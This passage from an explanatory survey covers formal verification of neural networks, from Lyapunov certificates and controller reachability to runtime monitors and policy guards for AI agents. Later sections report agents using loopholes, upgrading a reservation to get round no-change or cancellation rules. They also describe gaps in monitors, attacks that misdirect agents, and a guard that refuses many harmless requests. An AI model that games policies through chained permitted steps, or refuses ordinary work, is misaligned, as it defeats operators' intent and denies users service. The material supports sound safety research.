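V behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which decreases until the pendulum hangs still. For example, the two-neuron network V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a Lyapunov function for the system f(x) = −x. It equals |x|, so the first two conditions hold. V also decreases over time whenever x is not zero, because it changes at the rate −x for positive x, where its slope is 1, and at the rate x for negative x, where its slope is −1.

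The conditions guarantee that a system will come to rest if it starts in a set of the form V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the region, since V would have to rise for the system to leave that set. There is no such guarantee for a system that starts elsewhere in the region, because it may leave the region first.

A barrier certificate is a function B that proves a system never reaches an unsafe state. In one common form, B is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing as the system moves wherever B = 0. B therefore cannot rise above zero, so the system cannot become unsafe. For example, if a system follows dx/dt = −x, starts with |x| ≤ 1 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2, then B(x) = |x| − 1.5 is a barrier certificate.

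For realistic machines, finding V or B by hand is difficult, so researchers train a neural network to find one:

1. The learner samples states and trains V to satisfy the conditions there, using a loss that penalises violations. It can train the controller, the part that steers the machine, at the same time.
2. A verifier checks the conditions at every state in the region.
3. If it finds counterexamples, the learner adds them to its data and resumes training.
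4. If it proves that none exist, V is a valid certificate.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function for vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids. It starts from 30,000 pairs of states and adds 20 slightly altered copies of every counterexample. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also trains both, for a system with three state variables. It looks for counterexamples with a gradient attack that takes little compute before calling the SMT solver dReal for the proof.

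The loop may never end. If the learner finds no certificate, the system may still be stable, and a larger network or another random start might produce one.

### Ten state variables in 77 seconds

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fastest versions of this loop. Its verifier relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each one, as |x| is on either side of zero. A linear function on such a region is lowest at a corner, so the verifier can show that V is positive by checking only the corners. The slope of V is also constant within a region, so the only nonlinear part of the third condition is the machine's own dynamics. The verifier handles that part with branch and bound, on many regions in parallel.

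Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every region where a condition fails, whereas most verifiers stop at the first one. In an early training round for the Lorenz system, a standard test case with three state variables, Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found one counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve then found 220 more within the next ten seconds, giving the learner many more examples to learn from.

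The largest test used a model of an epidemic spreading between ten groups, with one state variable per group. Hyperlyve learned a Lyapunov function and proved it valid in 77 seconds on average. Fossil, an older tool that uses dReal, succeeded in four of five runs with six state variables and four of five with seven, and reached the one-hour limit with eight or more. Yarbrough and colleagues report no failed runs for Hyperlyve, but they developed the tool and ran the tests themselves.

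The difficulty depends on the controller as well as the number of state variables. A two-jointed robot arm has just four state variables, but its controller is a neural network with four layers of 64 neurons, and Hyperlyve took 53 minutes to learn and verify a certificate for it. The controller was already trained, since Hyperlyve learns only the certificate. Checking the finished certificate took 143 seconds, so earlier rounds took most of the time. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which had to treat the whole region as one problem, could not check the same certificate within an hour. Hyperlyve's check for the third condition leaves out a box around the resting state that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction, while competing tools leave out between 10⁻⁴ and 0.1.

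Success rates for barrier certificates also fall as systems grow. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate. The method succeeded on 61% of 1,000 test systems overall, with rates of 82% for systems with two state variables and 50% for those with five. Fossil succeeded on 95% of the two-variable systems but a much smaller share of the five-variable ones. PENBMI, a conventional numerical solver, succeeded on 36% overall.

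*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate verification step. Like certified training, it computes the loss over whole sets of states, and it designs that loss so that a low enough value proves the certificate valid. Training may not converge to such a value. In tests with ten random starts, some configurations always succeeded and one succeeded only three times.

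All of these methods need more computation as systems get larger. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every case. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up branch and bound on GPUs and tests it on six systems, but reports that computation still grows rapidly with the number of state variables and that current methods can't handle large networked systems.

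## What can be proved when a network controls an aircraft, car or robot?

The best verifiers can settle every VNN-COMP question about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but none of those questions is about whether two aircraft will collide. A typical property requires the network to advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, which covers a single run of the network. In flight, the aircraft turns as advised, which changes the next sensor readings, and the network advises again a second later. A network could satisfy the property every time and still cause a collision, for example by alternating between left and right turns.

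Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the aircraft and the networks together and found collisions. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and the aircraft that receives the advice follows it immediately. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Take every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation.
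2. Calculate every state that could have led there one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those states and discard any in which they would have given different advice.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves safety, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. The system is inactive at that distance, so such a state is the start of a path to a collision.

Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the networks to keep the number of runs finite, so a proof covers only the system with rounding. When they could not prove safety, they refined the grid until they found collisions that also happen without rounding. With tighter limits on the advised aircraft's speed, they proved the rounded system safe. The networks are a compressed version of an early prototype's lookup table, so the collisions do not show that any aircraft in service is at risk.

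Rounding is practical only for networks with few inputs, because each extra input multiplies the number of grid points. Most tools instead use reachability analysis to follow whole sets of states forwards in time.

### How errors grow from step to step

Suppose a robot is at a distance x from a line it should follow. Its controller outputs u = −x + e, where e is a sensor error, and the robot moves to x + 0.1u. Let x lie in [0.9, 1.1] and e in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the next position as follows:

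1. The output u lies in [−1.2, −0.8].
2. So 0.1u lies in [−0.12, −0.08].
3. Adding the bounds on x gives a next position in [0.78, 1.02].

The robot could reach 0.78 only if it were at 0.9 while its controller responded to a position of 1.1. Substituting the formula for u rules this out, because the next position is then x + 0.1(−x + e) = 0.9x + 0.1e, which lies in [0.80, 1.00].

The difference is only 0.02 at each end, but the next step starts from the wider interval. If an interval extends r on either side of its centre, the next one extends 1.1r + 0.01 when the calculation treats x and u as independent, and 0.9r + 0.01 when it keeps their dependence. Starting from 0.1, r grows without limit under the first formula and stays at 0.1 under the second.

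| Steps | x and u treated as independent | Dependence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.78, 1.02] | [0.80, 1.00] |
| 10 | [−0.07, 0.77] | [0.25, 0.45] |
| 20 | [−1.12, 1.37] | [0.02, 0.22] |
| 50 | [−23.4, 23.4] | [−0.09, 0.11] |

The robot never gets further than 1.1 from the line. A verifier that ignored the dependence could prove that the robot stays within 1.2 of the line for 18 steps, but no longer.

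Real controllers are networks, which tools approximate with short formulas. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, bounds the network with straight lines and describes the machine's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval for the error. It then combines the two symbolically, which preserves much of the dependence of the network's output on the machine's state. Tools can also split the set of starting states into smaller pieces.

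### What ARCH-COMP's tools can prove

ARCH-COMP's category for machines controlled by neural networks is a "friendly competition" that compares verification tools without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks. The table leaves out immrax, which solved altered versions of the problems. The times in the table cover every other tool that settled an instance.

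| Benchmark | State variables | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved | 0.5–3 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | all proved | 0.1–66 s |
| Simple car | 4 | proved | 7–11 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance, eight cases | 3 | 3 proved, 5 refuted | under 1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved | 0.6–4 s |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 1 proved, 1 refuted | 0.4 s–14 min |
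| Airplane | 12 | refuted | 2–7 s |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | proved | 3–7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved | 33 s–58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | open | – |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | both proved | 2 s–7 min |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | proved for a smaller starting set | 4 min |

The cruise-control benchmark shows how narrow these proofs are. One car follows another at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres, and the car in front starts to slow. The tools proved that for the next five seconds the gap stays above a safe distance, defined as 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The proof does not cover anything after those five seconds, or a third car pulling into the gap. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, a pilot may respond to each piece of advice with any of several accelerations, but the tools checked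 only two fixed ways of choosing among them.

Two benchmarks, an airplane and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), have 12 state variables each, the most in the competition. Refuting the airplane's specification took seconds because one flight that violates it is enough. The quadrotor has to reach a given height and stay close to it. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

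The open problems have only four variables each. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds must span 500 steps without letting the error grow too much. For the docking spacecraft, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft, and every tool tried on this nonlinear rule has failed. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed "explodes".

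Timing assumptions can change a verdict. Most of the tools assume that the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. immrax assumes that it reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found that the single pendulum's controller violates the specification that the other three tools had proved. (For the rotating body, the report lists immrax's result as a refutation in one place and a proof in another.)

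Progress in this category has slowed. Five tools took part in 2024 and five in 2025. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) reported better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold, but *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) found only slight improvements in speed. In 2026 the organisers reused the benchmarks, one tool dropped out, and the list of solved problems hardly changed. JuliaReach became faster, however, cutting its longest proof from 40 minutes to 14.

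On the navigation benchmark, training made more difference than any of these software improvements. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the conventionally trained controller and 2 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states. All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. VNN-COMP's tools handle far larger networks, but they only have to bound each one once.

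### When the input is a camera image

ARCH-COMP's controllers receive quantities such as distance and speed directly. If a controller receives camera images instead, verification must account for every image the camera could produce from a given position, and nobody has a formula for that set of images. Local robustness covers small changes to the pixels of one image, but not skid marks, rain or a low sun. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few closed-loop studies handle camera images directly.

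One solution is to use the rules of perspective to calculate what the camera sees from each position, as *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does for a landing aircraft. This gives a mathematical link between position and picture, but it requires a scene simple enough to describe geometrically.

A more flexible solution is to train a second network to generate the pictures. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. (The first author is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz developed Reluplex.) The team trained an image generator on 10,000 simulated pictures of a 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two "latent" values for other variation,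 such as which part of the painted centreline is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller produces one network with four inputs, which ordinary verifiers can handle.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. They proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centreline, and pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, settles near the middle of the runway within 16 seconds.

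The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Extreme latent values caused odd artefacts in some of these, so Katz and colleagues excluded those values, which narrowed the claim. To check for pictures the generator could not produce, they measured how far each training picture was from the closest one it could. The training pictures did not cover other weather or times of day, and this test cannot reveal such gaps.

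The generated picture may not have to match the real one in every detail. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires only that the controller react to both in the same way, but someone still has to show that it would do so in situations where no real picture has been taken.

### An emergency brake, cell by cell

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the same idea to a car that has to stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided these distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

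At first the analysis could not prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car at the far end of the range. In one control period of 0.05 seconds, a car at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle can just cross into the next cell. The analysis records only which cells the car may have reached, so it must then allow for the car being at the nearest edge of the new cell. The same step repeats in each period until, according to the analysis, the car could reach the obstacle.

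Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by joining several copies of the generator, controller and car into one network and bounding several periods at once. With three periods, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations had found failures in 3,463, and the other 3,868 remained undecided. Running the controller half as often left only 7% of cells undecided, because the car moved further between checks. The car also braked slightly worse.

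In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the remaining 3,464. They calculated which states the car could reach after part of the journey, then worked backwards from the crash to find the states that could lead to it. If the two sets have no states in common, the car is safe, and neither calculation has to cover the whole journey. This method proved 3,774 cells safe that their other techniques could not. The full analysis took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

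Most of those failures would happen with any controller. In this model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so stopping from a speed v takes at least v²/15.86 metres. By that formula, no controller could avoid failure from about 32% of the starting states, and Akinwande and colleagues found failures in 35% of the cells.

The proof assumes that the car's speed is known exactly, that its brakes follow a simple equation, and that the camera produces only pictures the generator can also produce. The last assumption is doubtful because the generator gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene, even though the pictures are only 32 by 32 grey pixels from a driving simulator. Its output scored 0.449 for structural similarity to simulator pictures left out of its training, where 1 is a perfect match.

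Akinwande and colleagues also built a better image model for colour pictures, with a similarity of 0.823. Its latent values represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. With this model they had settled 82% of the cells after 550 hours and estimated that the whole grid would take about 3,600 hours. They also replaced the part of the controller that reads distance from the picture, because the original uses attention. The original had an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the replacement, but in ten hours they could verify only 10 cells with the original and 120 with the replacement. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects even the better model's pictures to those of a real camera.

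### Overriding the network

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove that a simpler component will prevent unsafe actions. This component, called a runtime monitor or shield, checks each action before the machine carries it out and can replace any that might lead to danger.

For the braking car, a monitor could follow this rule every 0.05 seconds:

1. Measure the distance d and the speed v.
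2. Calculate d − 0.05v, the distance that would remain if the network did not brake before the next check.
3. If that is at least v²/15.86, let the network decide. Otherwise, brake fully.

Suppose the car can stop in time at one check. If the monitor lets the network act, the car can still stop in time at the next check, because the rule assumes the network will not brake between checks. If the monitor brakes, the car is already making that stop. A car that can stop in time at the start therefore never hits the obstacle. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so it holds for a network of any size or design. It does assume that the car cannot accelerate, and a network that controlled the accelerator would need a larger margin.

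Given the true distance, this monitor would protect the car in nearly every state from which it can still stop, and the check takes only a few arithmetic operations. But the braking network's main task is to estimate that distance from a picture. A monitor that used the same estimate would have the same errors, so the monitor needs another sensor, such as radar, whose accuracy engineers can justify separately.

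Safety margins also make the monitor override the network earlier. At 20 metres per second, the monitor takes over when the obstacle is 26 metres away. Allowing for a two-metre sensor error and a half-second braking delay raises this to 38 metres, so the car brakes hard in situations that the network might have handled smoothly. If the margin is too small, the proof no longer applies to the real car. On a road where the brakes work at half strength, a car that starts braking at 26 metres is still moving at about 14 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle.

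The monitor also needs a safe fallback action. A car or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in the air cannot, and stopping a car on a motorway creates new dangers. For machines with more complicated motion, computing which states are still safe may take too long to do between control steps. Designers can do that work in advance by finding a barrier certificate, which the monitor then only has to evaluate.

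Monitors that interpret a scene have the same problem with perception. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) describes a system that checks landing sites for drones. It turns the output of the drone's perception into a symbolic description of the ground, then applies safety rules that a language model drafted and people reviewed. Engineers can inspect those rules and reason about them formally, but if the perception network labels a pond as grass, the system will apply the rules correctly and still approve a landing on water.

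## What can be proved about language models and AI agents?

A language model is a neural network, so the methods used to verify collision-avoidance networks and image classifiers apply to it in principle. In practice, large language models are far beyond what these methods can handle. VGG-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP, has 138 million parameters, while Qwen3.8-27B, a language model of moderate size, has 27 billion. Size is only part of the problem, since α,β-CROWN did not settle many questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

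### Attention, words and missing specifications

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention layer scores other tokens by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).

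If each score lies between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately must allow for both being 0.88 at once, which is impossible because they add up to 1. Interval arithmetic lost precision on the two-neuron network in the same way, but a large language model has dozens of attention layers, and the error can grow from one layer to the next. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have addressed transformer verification only "sparingly so far".

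It is also hard to decide which inputs a proof about text should cover. Slightly darkening a pixel leaves a picture almost unchanged, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Testing every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. The model also writes its answer one token at a time and takes each token back as input, so a proof about a whole answer might have to cover hundreds of steps.

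Even a perfect verifier would need a specification, and nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" as an inequality on a network's outputs.

These difficulties mostly disappear when an environment is small enough to check every case. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each state of a simulated environment to a language model in a prompt and records the action the model chooses. A model checker then uses this complete map of what can happen to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The method uses only the language model's answers, so the model's internal design doesn't matter. Querying the language model takes most of the running time. The result assumes that the language model sees only the current state and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Open conversation has far too many states for this method.

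### Proofs about sentences

safeNLP, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues still used in 2026, covers text but leaves the language model out of the proof. One of its two tasks is to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) explains that laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves inspired this choice. The data come from a collection called R-U-A-Robot, which sorts sentences into those that call for disclosure, those that don't, and ambiguous ones. The other task is to recognise medical questions.

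Each proof involves four steps:

1. Sentence-BERT, a transformer, converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 30 dimensions by the time it reaches the classifier.
2. The classifier, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and two outputs, labels the embedding.
3. The benchmark's designers alter the sentence in various ways, embed the altered versions, and draw a box around them in the 30-dimensional space.
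4. The verifier proves that every point in the box gets the right label, or finds a point that does not.

The benchmark has 1,080 such regions, and α,β-CROWN settled nearly all of them in 2026. This is unsurprising for such a small classifier.

A proof for "Are you a robot?" covers every sentence whose embedding falls in the box, including the altered versions that the designers embedded, but it does not identify the others. "Am I speaking with a person?" has much the same meaning, but its embedding may fall outside the box. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, so nothing guarantees that the model embeds similar questions close together. A counterexample that the verifier finds also may not be the embedding of any sentence.

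Making the boxes smaller makes proofs easier but less useful. As one extreme, *NLP Verification* used cubes with ε = 0.005 around each embedded sentence, a size chosen so that verifiers would succeed on a very high share of them. A cube that small may contain no other sentence, although a similar region around a picture contains countless other pictures. *ANTONIO* (2023) calls the result of applying the picture method unchanged to text "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", because it gives no more assurance than measuring accuracy. A larger box can contain more rephrasings, but it may also include sentences with a different meaning, and a proof would then guarantee the wrong label for them.

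### Small transformers

Some researchers are trying to prove properties of the transformer itself. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) deals with transformers that score each label for a given input and do not generate text. It looks for the largest perturbation bound ε for which the predicted label provably stays the same, so the property is still local robustness.

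Researchers who study the inner workings of a transformer often report that one attention head, a unit within an attention layer, focuses on a particular token, but they may have checked this on only one input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks to prove such claims for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Showing that a head gives one token the most weight only requires proving that this token's score is the highest, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. This avoids bounding softmax, although other parts of the network still require over-approximation.

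Researchers are still looking for better ways to bound attention. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) targets models on the scale of BERT-tiny, which has two layers and about 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million. One of its tests covers the attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer, using three sets of five paraphrased sentences. A certificate of this kind describes where a head directs its attention and does not establish that the model's output is correct or safe.

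### Checking an agent's actions

As with the braking car, developers can leave the network unverified and monitor its actions instead. They now do this for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent sends the name of a tool and arguments such as a reservation number. A program can intercept that call and check it against a policy before the tool runs.

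He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, describe a system that does this and also checks the agent's plans:

1. A language model reads the written policy and the descriptions of the tools and drafts logical formulas. People then check the formulas clause by clause and correct them.
2. The agent writes a plan in a small programming language, with explicit branches for what to do after each result.
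3. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, tries to prove that every path through the plan satisfies the formulas and that the plan cannot get stuck. If it fails, the agent gets an explanation and revises the plan, up to eight times.
4. As the agent works, a monitor adds each proposed call to the list of past calls and blocks it if the extended list would violate a formula.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of its plan.

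One airline rule requires a check that the passenger has not already flown before the agent cancels a reservation. As a formula, it reads:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checked the same reservation and returned "true". If the agent tries to cancel without the check, the monitor blocks the call and lets the agent try again after running the check.

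The proof about the plan does not guarantee what the agent will do, because the agent may depart from the plan. In 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with verified plans committed 12 violations without the monitor and none with it.

However, a monitor cannot force an agent to do something. Suppose a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, it has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has nothing to block. Soteria tries to prove in advance that the plan includes reading the file back, and checks at the end whether the agent did it.

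### What the guards achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and 43 longer tasks involving files and other software. The table shows the airline results with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Guard | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
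| None | 64% | 52% | 11 | $0.32 |
| NeMo Guardrails (a language model judges each call) | 70% | 54% | 11 | $0.33 |
| AgentSpec (rules checked at run time) | 62% | 56% | 7 | $0.34 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts (contracts checked at run time) | 56% | 50% | 8 | $0.33 |
| Soteria | 88% | 88% | 0 | $0.80 |

The count of zero violations is weaker evidence than it looks, because He and colleagues checked for violations using the same formulas that Soteria enforces. A working monitor should therefore produce zero. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

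The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because the benchmark has its own test for completion. In retail, the unguarded Opus agent often gathered information and then handed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. Soteria's plans specified which change to make and when, and 90% of the retail tasks succeeded. Opus completed fewer of the longer tasks with Soteria (19%) than without a guard (30%), but most of the unguarded completions involved violations.

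Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 51% and AgentSpec 48%, too close to separate reliably. Planning with Opus added a median delay of 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, and about 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of turns. The monitor adds very little delay because it compares recorded calls without running a solver.

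In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used Lean to prove that every call allowed by their guard's decision procedure satisfies a separate mathematical definition of the policy. They wrote the policy in Lean as permits, requirements and prohibitions. The guard allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no check fails because of missing data. The proof covers every possible history of calls, so the guard does not need a new proof for each call.

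Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 τ²-bench tasks. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of the 1,390 runs, but they carried out none with the guard. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused a call. When it also explained why, success was 70.9%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The formal rules covered only part of the written policy. A language model acting as judge flagged violations in 9.7% of the unguarded runs, nearly five times the share that broke the formal rules. It still flagged 5.6% of runs with the basic guard and 6.5% with explanations. Some of these flags pointed to requirements missing from the formal rules. Others were mistakes, such as flagging 18 cases where the guard had allowed phone roaming to be turned on because the line was abroad.

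The proof covers one link in a longer chain:

| Part of the system | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Turning the written policy into Lean rules | A language model's draft, corrected by hand |
| Reporting the state of the database | Assumed to be accurate |
| Recording that the customer agreed | A language model, in the τ²-bench tests |
| Deciding whether a call satisfies the rules | Proved in Lean |
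| Sending every consequential call through the guard | Assumed |
| What the agent writes to the customer | Not covered |

Sankar and colleagues showed why the last row matters in a second benchmark, DTap, where attackers try to misdirect the agent. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But in customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the text of the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% without it.

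### Checking what a model says

In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a service it sells for checking chatbots' prose answers. A customer uploads a document such as a leave policy, and the service extracts logical rules and variables from it for the customer to review and test. *VERAFI* (2025) traces this approach to Bayless and colleagues, who used language models to translate policies into a standard format for SMT solvers. When a chatbot later answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into statements about the same variables, and the service uses formal logic to check whether those statements agree with the rules. It reports the result but does not block the answer.

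Checking prose requires more translation than checking an agent's calls. A call already has a name and arguments, so most of the translation happens once, when people can review the rules. A language model has to translate prose every time, and nobody checks the result. AWS's documentation page *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation* lists a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each translation.

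AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "mathematical guarantees" and, by AWS's own figure, "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses. Both claims can hold only if the guarantee covers the logical step but not the translation of language into logic. In an example from AWS's documentation, the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. According to the documentation, the checks also add delay, which increases with the number of variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

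*PL-Guard* (2026) makes the uncertainty explicit by using a language model to estimate the probability that each relevant fact is true of a prompt and its answer. It then applies logical rules to those probabilities. On the XSTest benchmark, this reduced unsafe answers from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for a language model acting as judge. But it refused 14.4% of harmless requests, while the judge refused 5.2%. These results are measured error rates, not proofs, and another language model scored them.

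### The step without a proof

Translating a written policy into logic is a weak point in all these systems. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) states that neural translation methods "provide no correctness guarantees". The paper's method uses a verifier to filter translations, but a verifier can only compare a formula with another formal object, so it can't establish what the policy's author meant.

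*interwhen* (2026) has the same limit. It has a language model write a small checking program for each rule, such as one that compares a refund's destination with the original payment method. It then uses Lean to help verify these programs. Proving a program correct requires a formal statement of the rule, which someone must still derive from the English.

An English sentence often has no single correct formal translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports removing 48.43% of the data from existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its system then correctly translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences in two strictly filtered sets. A company's actual policy may contain many sentences like those removed.

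### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even correctly translated rules can permit a series of actions that defeats their purpose. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of the model acting as an airline agent. The policy did not allow changes to basic economy flights, but it let passengers change cabin, and passengers in other cabins could change their flights. The model therefore upgraded the customer's cabin and then changed the flight.

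He and colleagues found a similar case with GPT-5.4-mini. Their airline policy allows cancellation for business-class passengers, so the unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The agent received full credit on the benchmark, although He and colleagues consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had not checked whether the passenger had flown. But neither of the two cancellation formulas prohibits the upgrade, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and ran the missing check would satisfy both.

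Logical rules can also govern sequences of actions. A rule could forbid the agent from cancelling any reservation it has just upgraded, and the monitor would enforce it every time. Anthropic found that its model stopped using the loophole once the policy stated that no route to a flight change was acceptable. But both remedies require someone to notice the loophole, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the number of tools.

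A stricter guard can forbid everything its designers have not explicitly approved. One Soteria mode allows only the steps in a verified plan, but it blocks even a harmless request to look up a second reservation. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard let agents read approved records but did not let them change anything. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom was the exception because its legitimate tasks rarely required changes. Success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

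Harm can also build up across several agents. Suppose two agents can each spend up to $100 from the same account, and a separate monitor checks each one. The account can lose $200 even if both monitors enforce their limits perfectly. Preventing this requires a limit on total spending and a monitor with access to both agents' calls.

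## How far can AI systems now write the proofs?

LeanGuard's proof is about ordinary software, which people could prove correct long before anyone tried to do the same with neural networks. They seldom did, because the proofs took so much labour to write. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* repeats the figures the DeepMind researchers cite, twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs faithfully. These are most likely person-years, the combined working time of a team. In 2026, language models began to write long proofs about real software in weeks and shorter ones in hours.

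### Propose, check, repeat

Most of these systems use the same loop. Someone first fixes the statement to be proved, and then:

1. The model writes a proof in Lean.
2. Lean's front end tries to expand the proof into elementary logical steps. If it fails, it returns an error that shows where the proof broke down and what remains to be proved.
3. The model reads the error and tries again.
4. Once the expansion works, the kernel checks each elementary step. If every step passes, the proof is complete.

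A small theorem shows how an error can guide the next attempt. Lean defines addition of whole numbers by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Suppose the model has to prove that 0 + n = n for every n, and it first tries to prove this by definition alone. Lean rejects the attempt because the rules apply only when the number on the right is 0 or has the form m + 1, and here it is an unknown n. The error shows that the two sides don't match as they stand, so the model tries induction, and Lean accepts the new proof. The first rule gives the base case, 0 + 0 = 0. For the inductive step, if 0 + n = n, then the second rule gives 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1.

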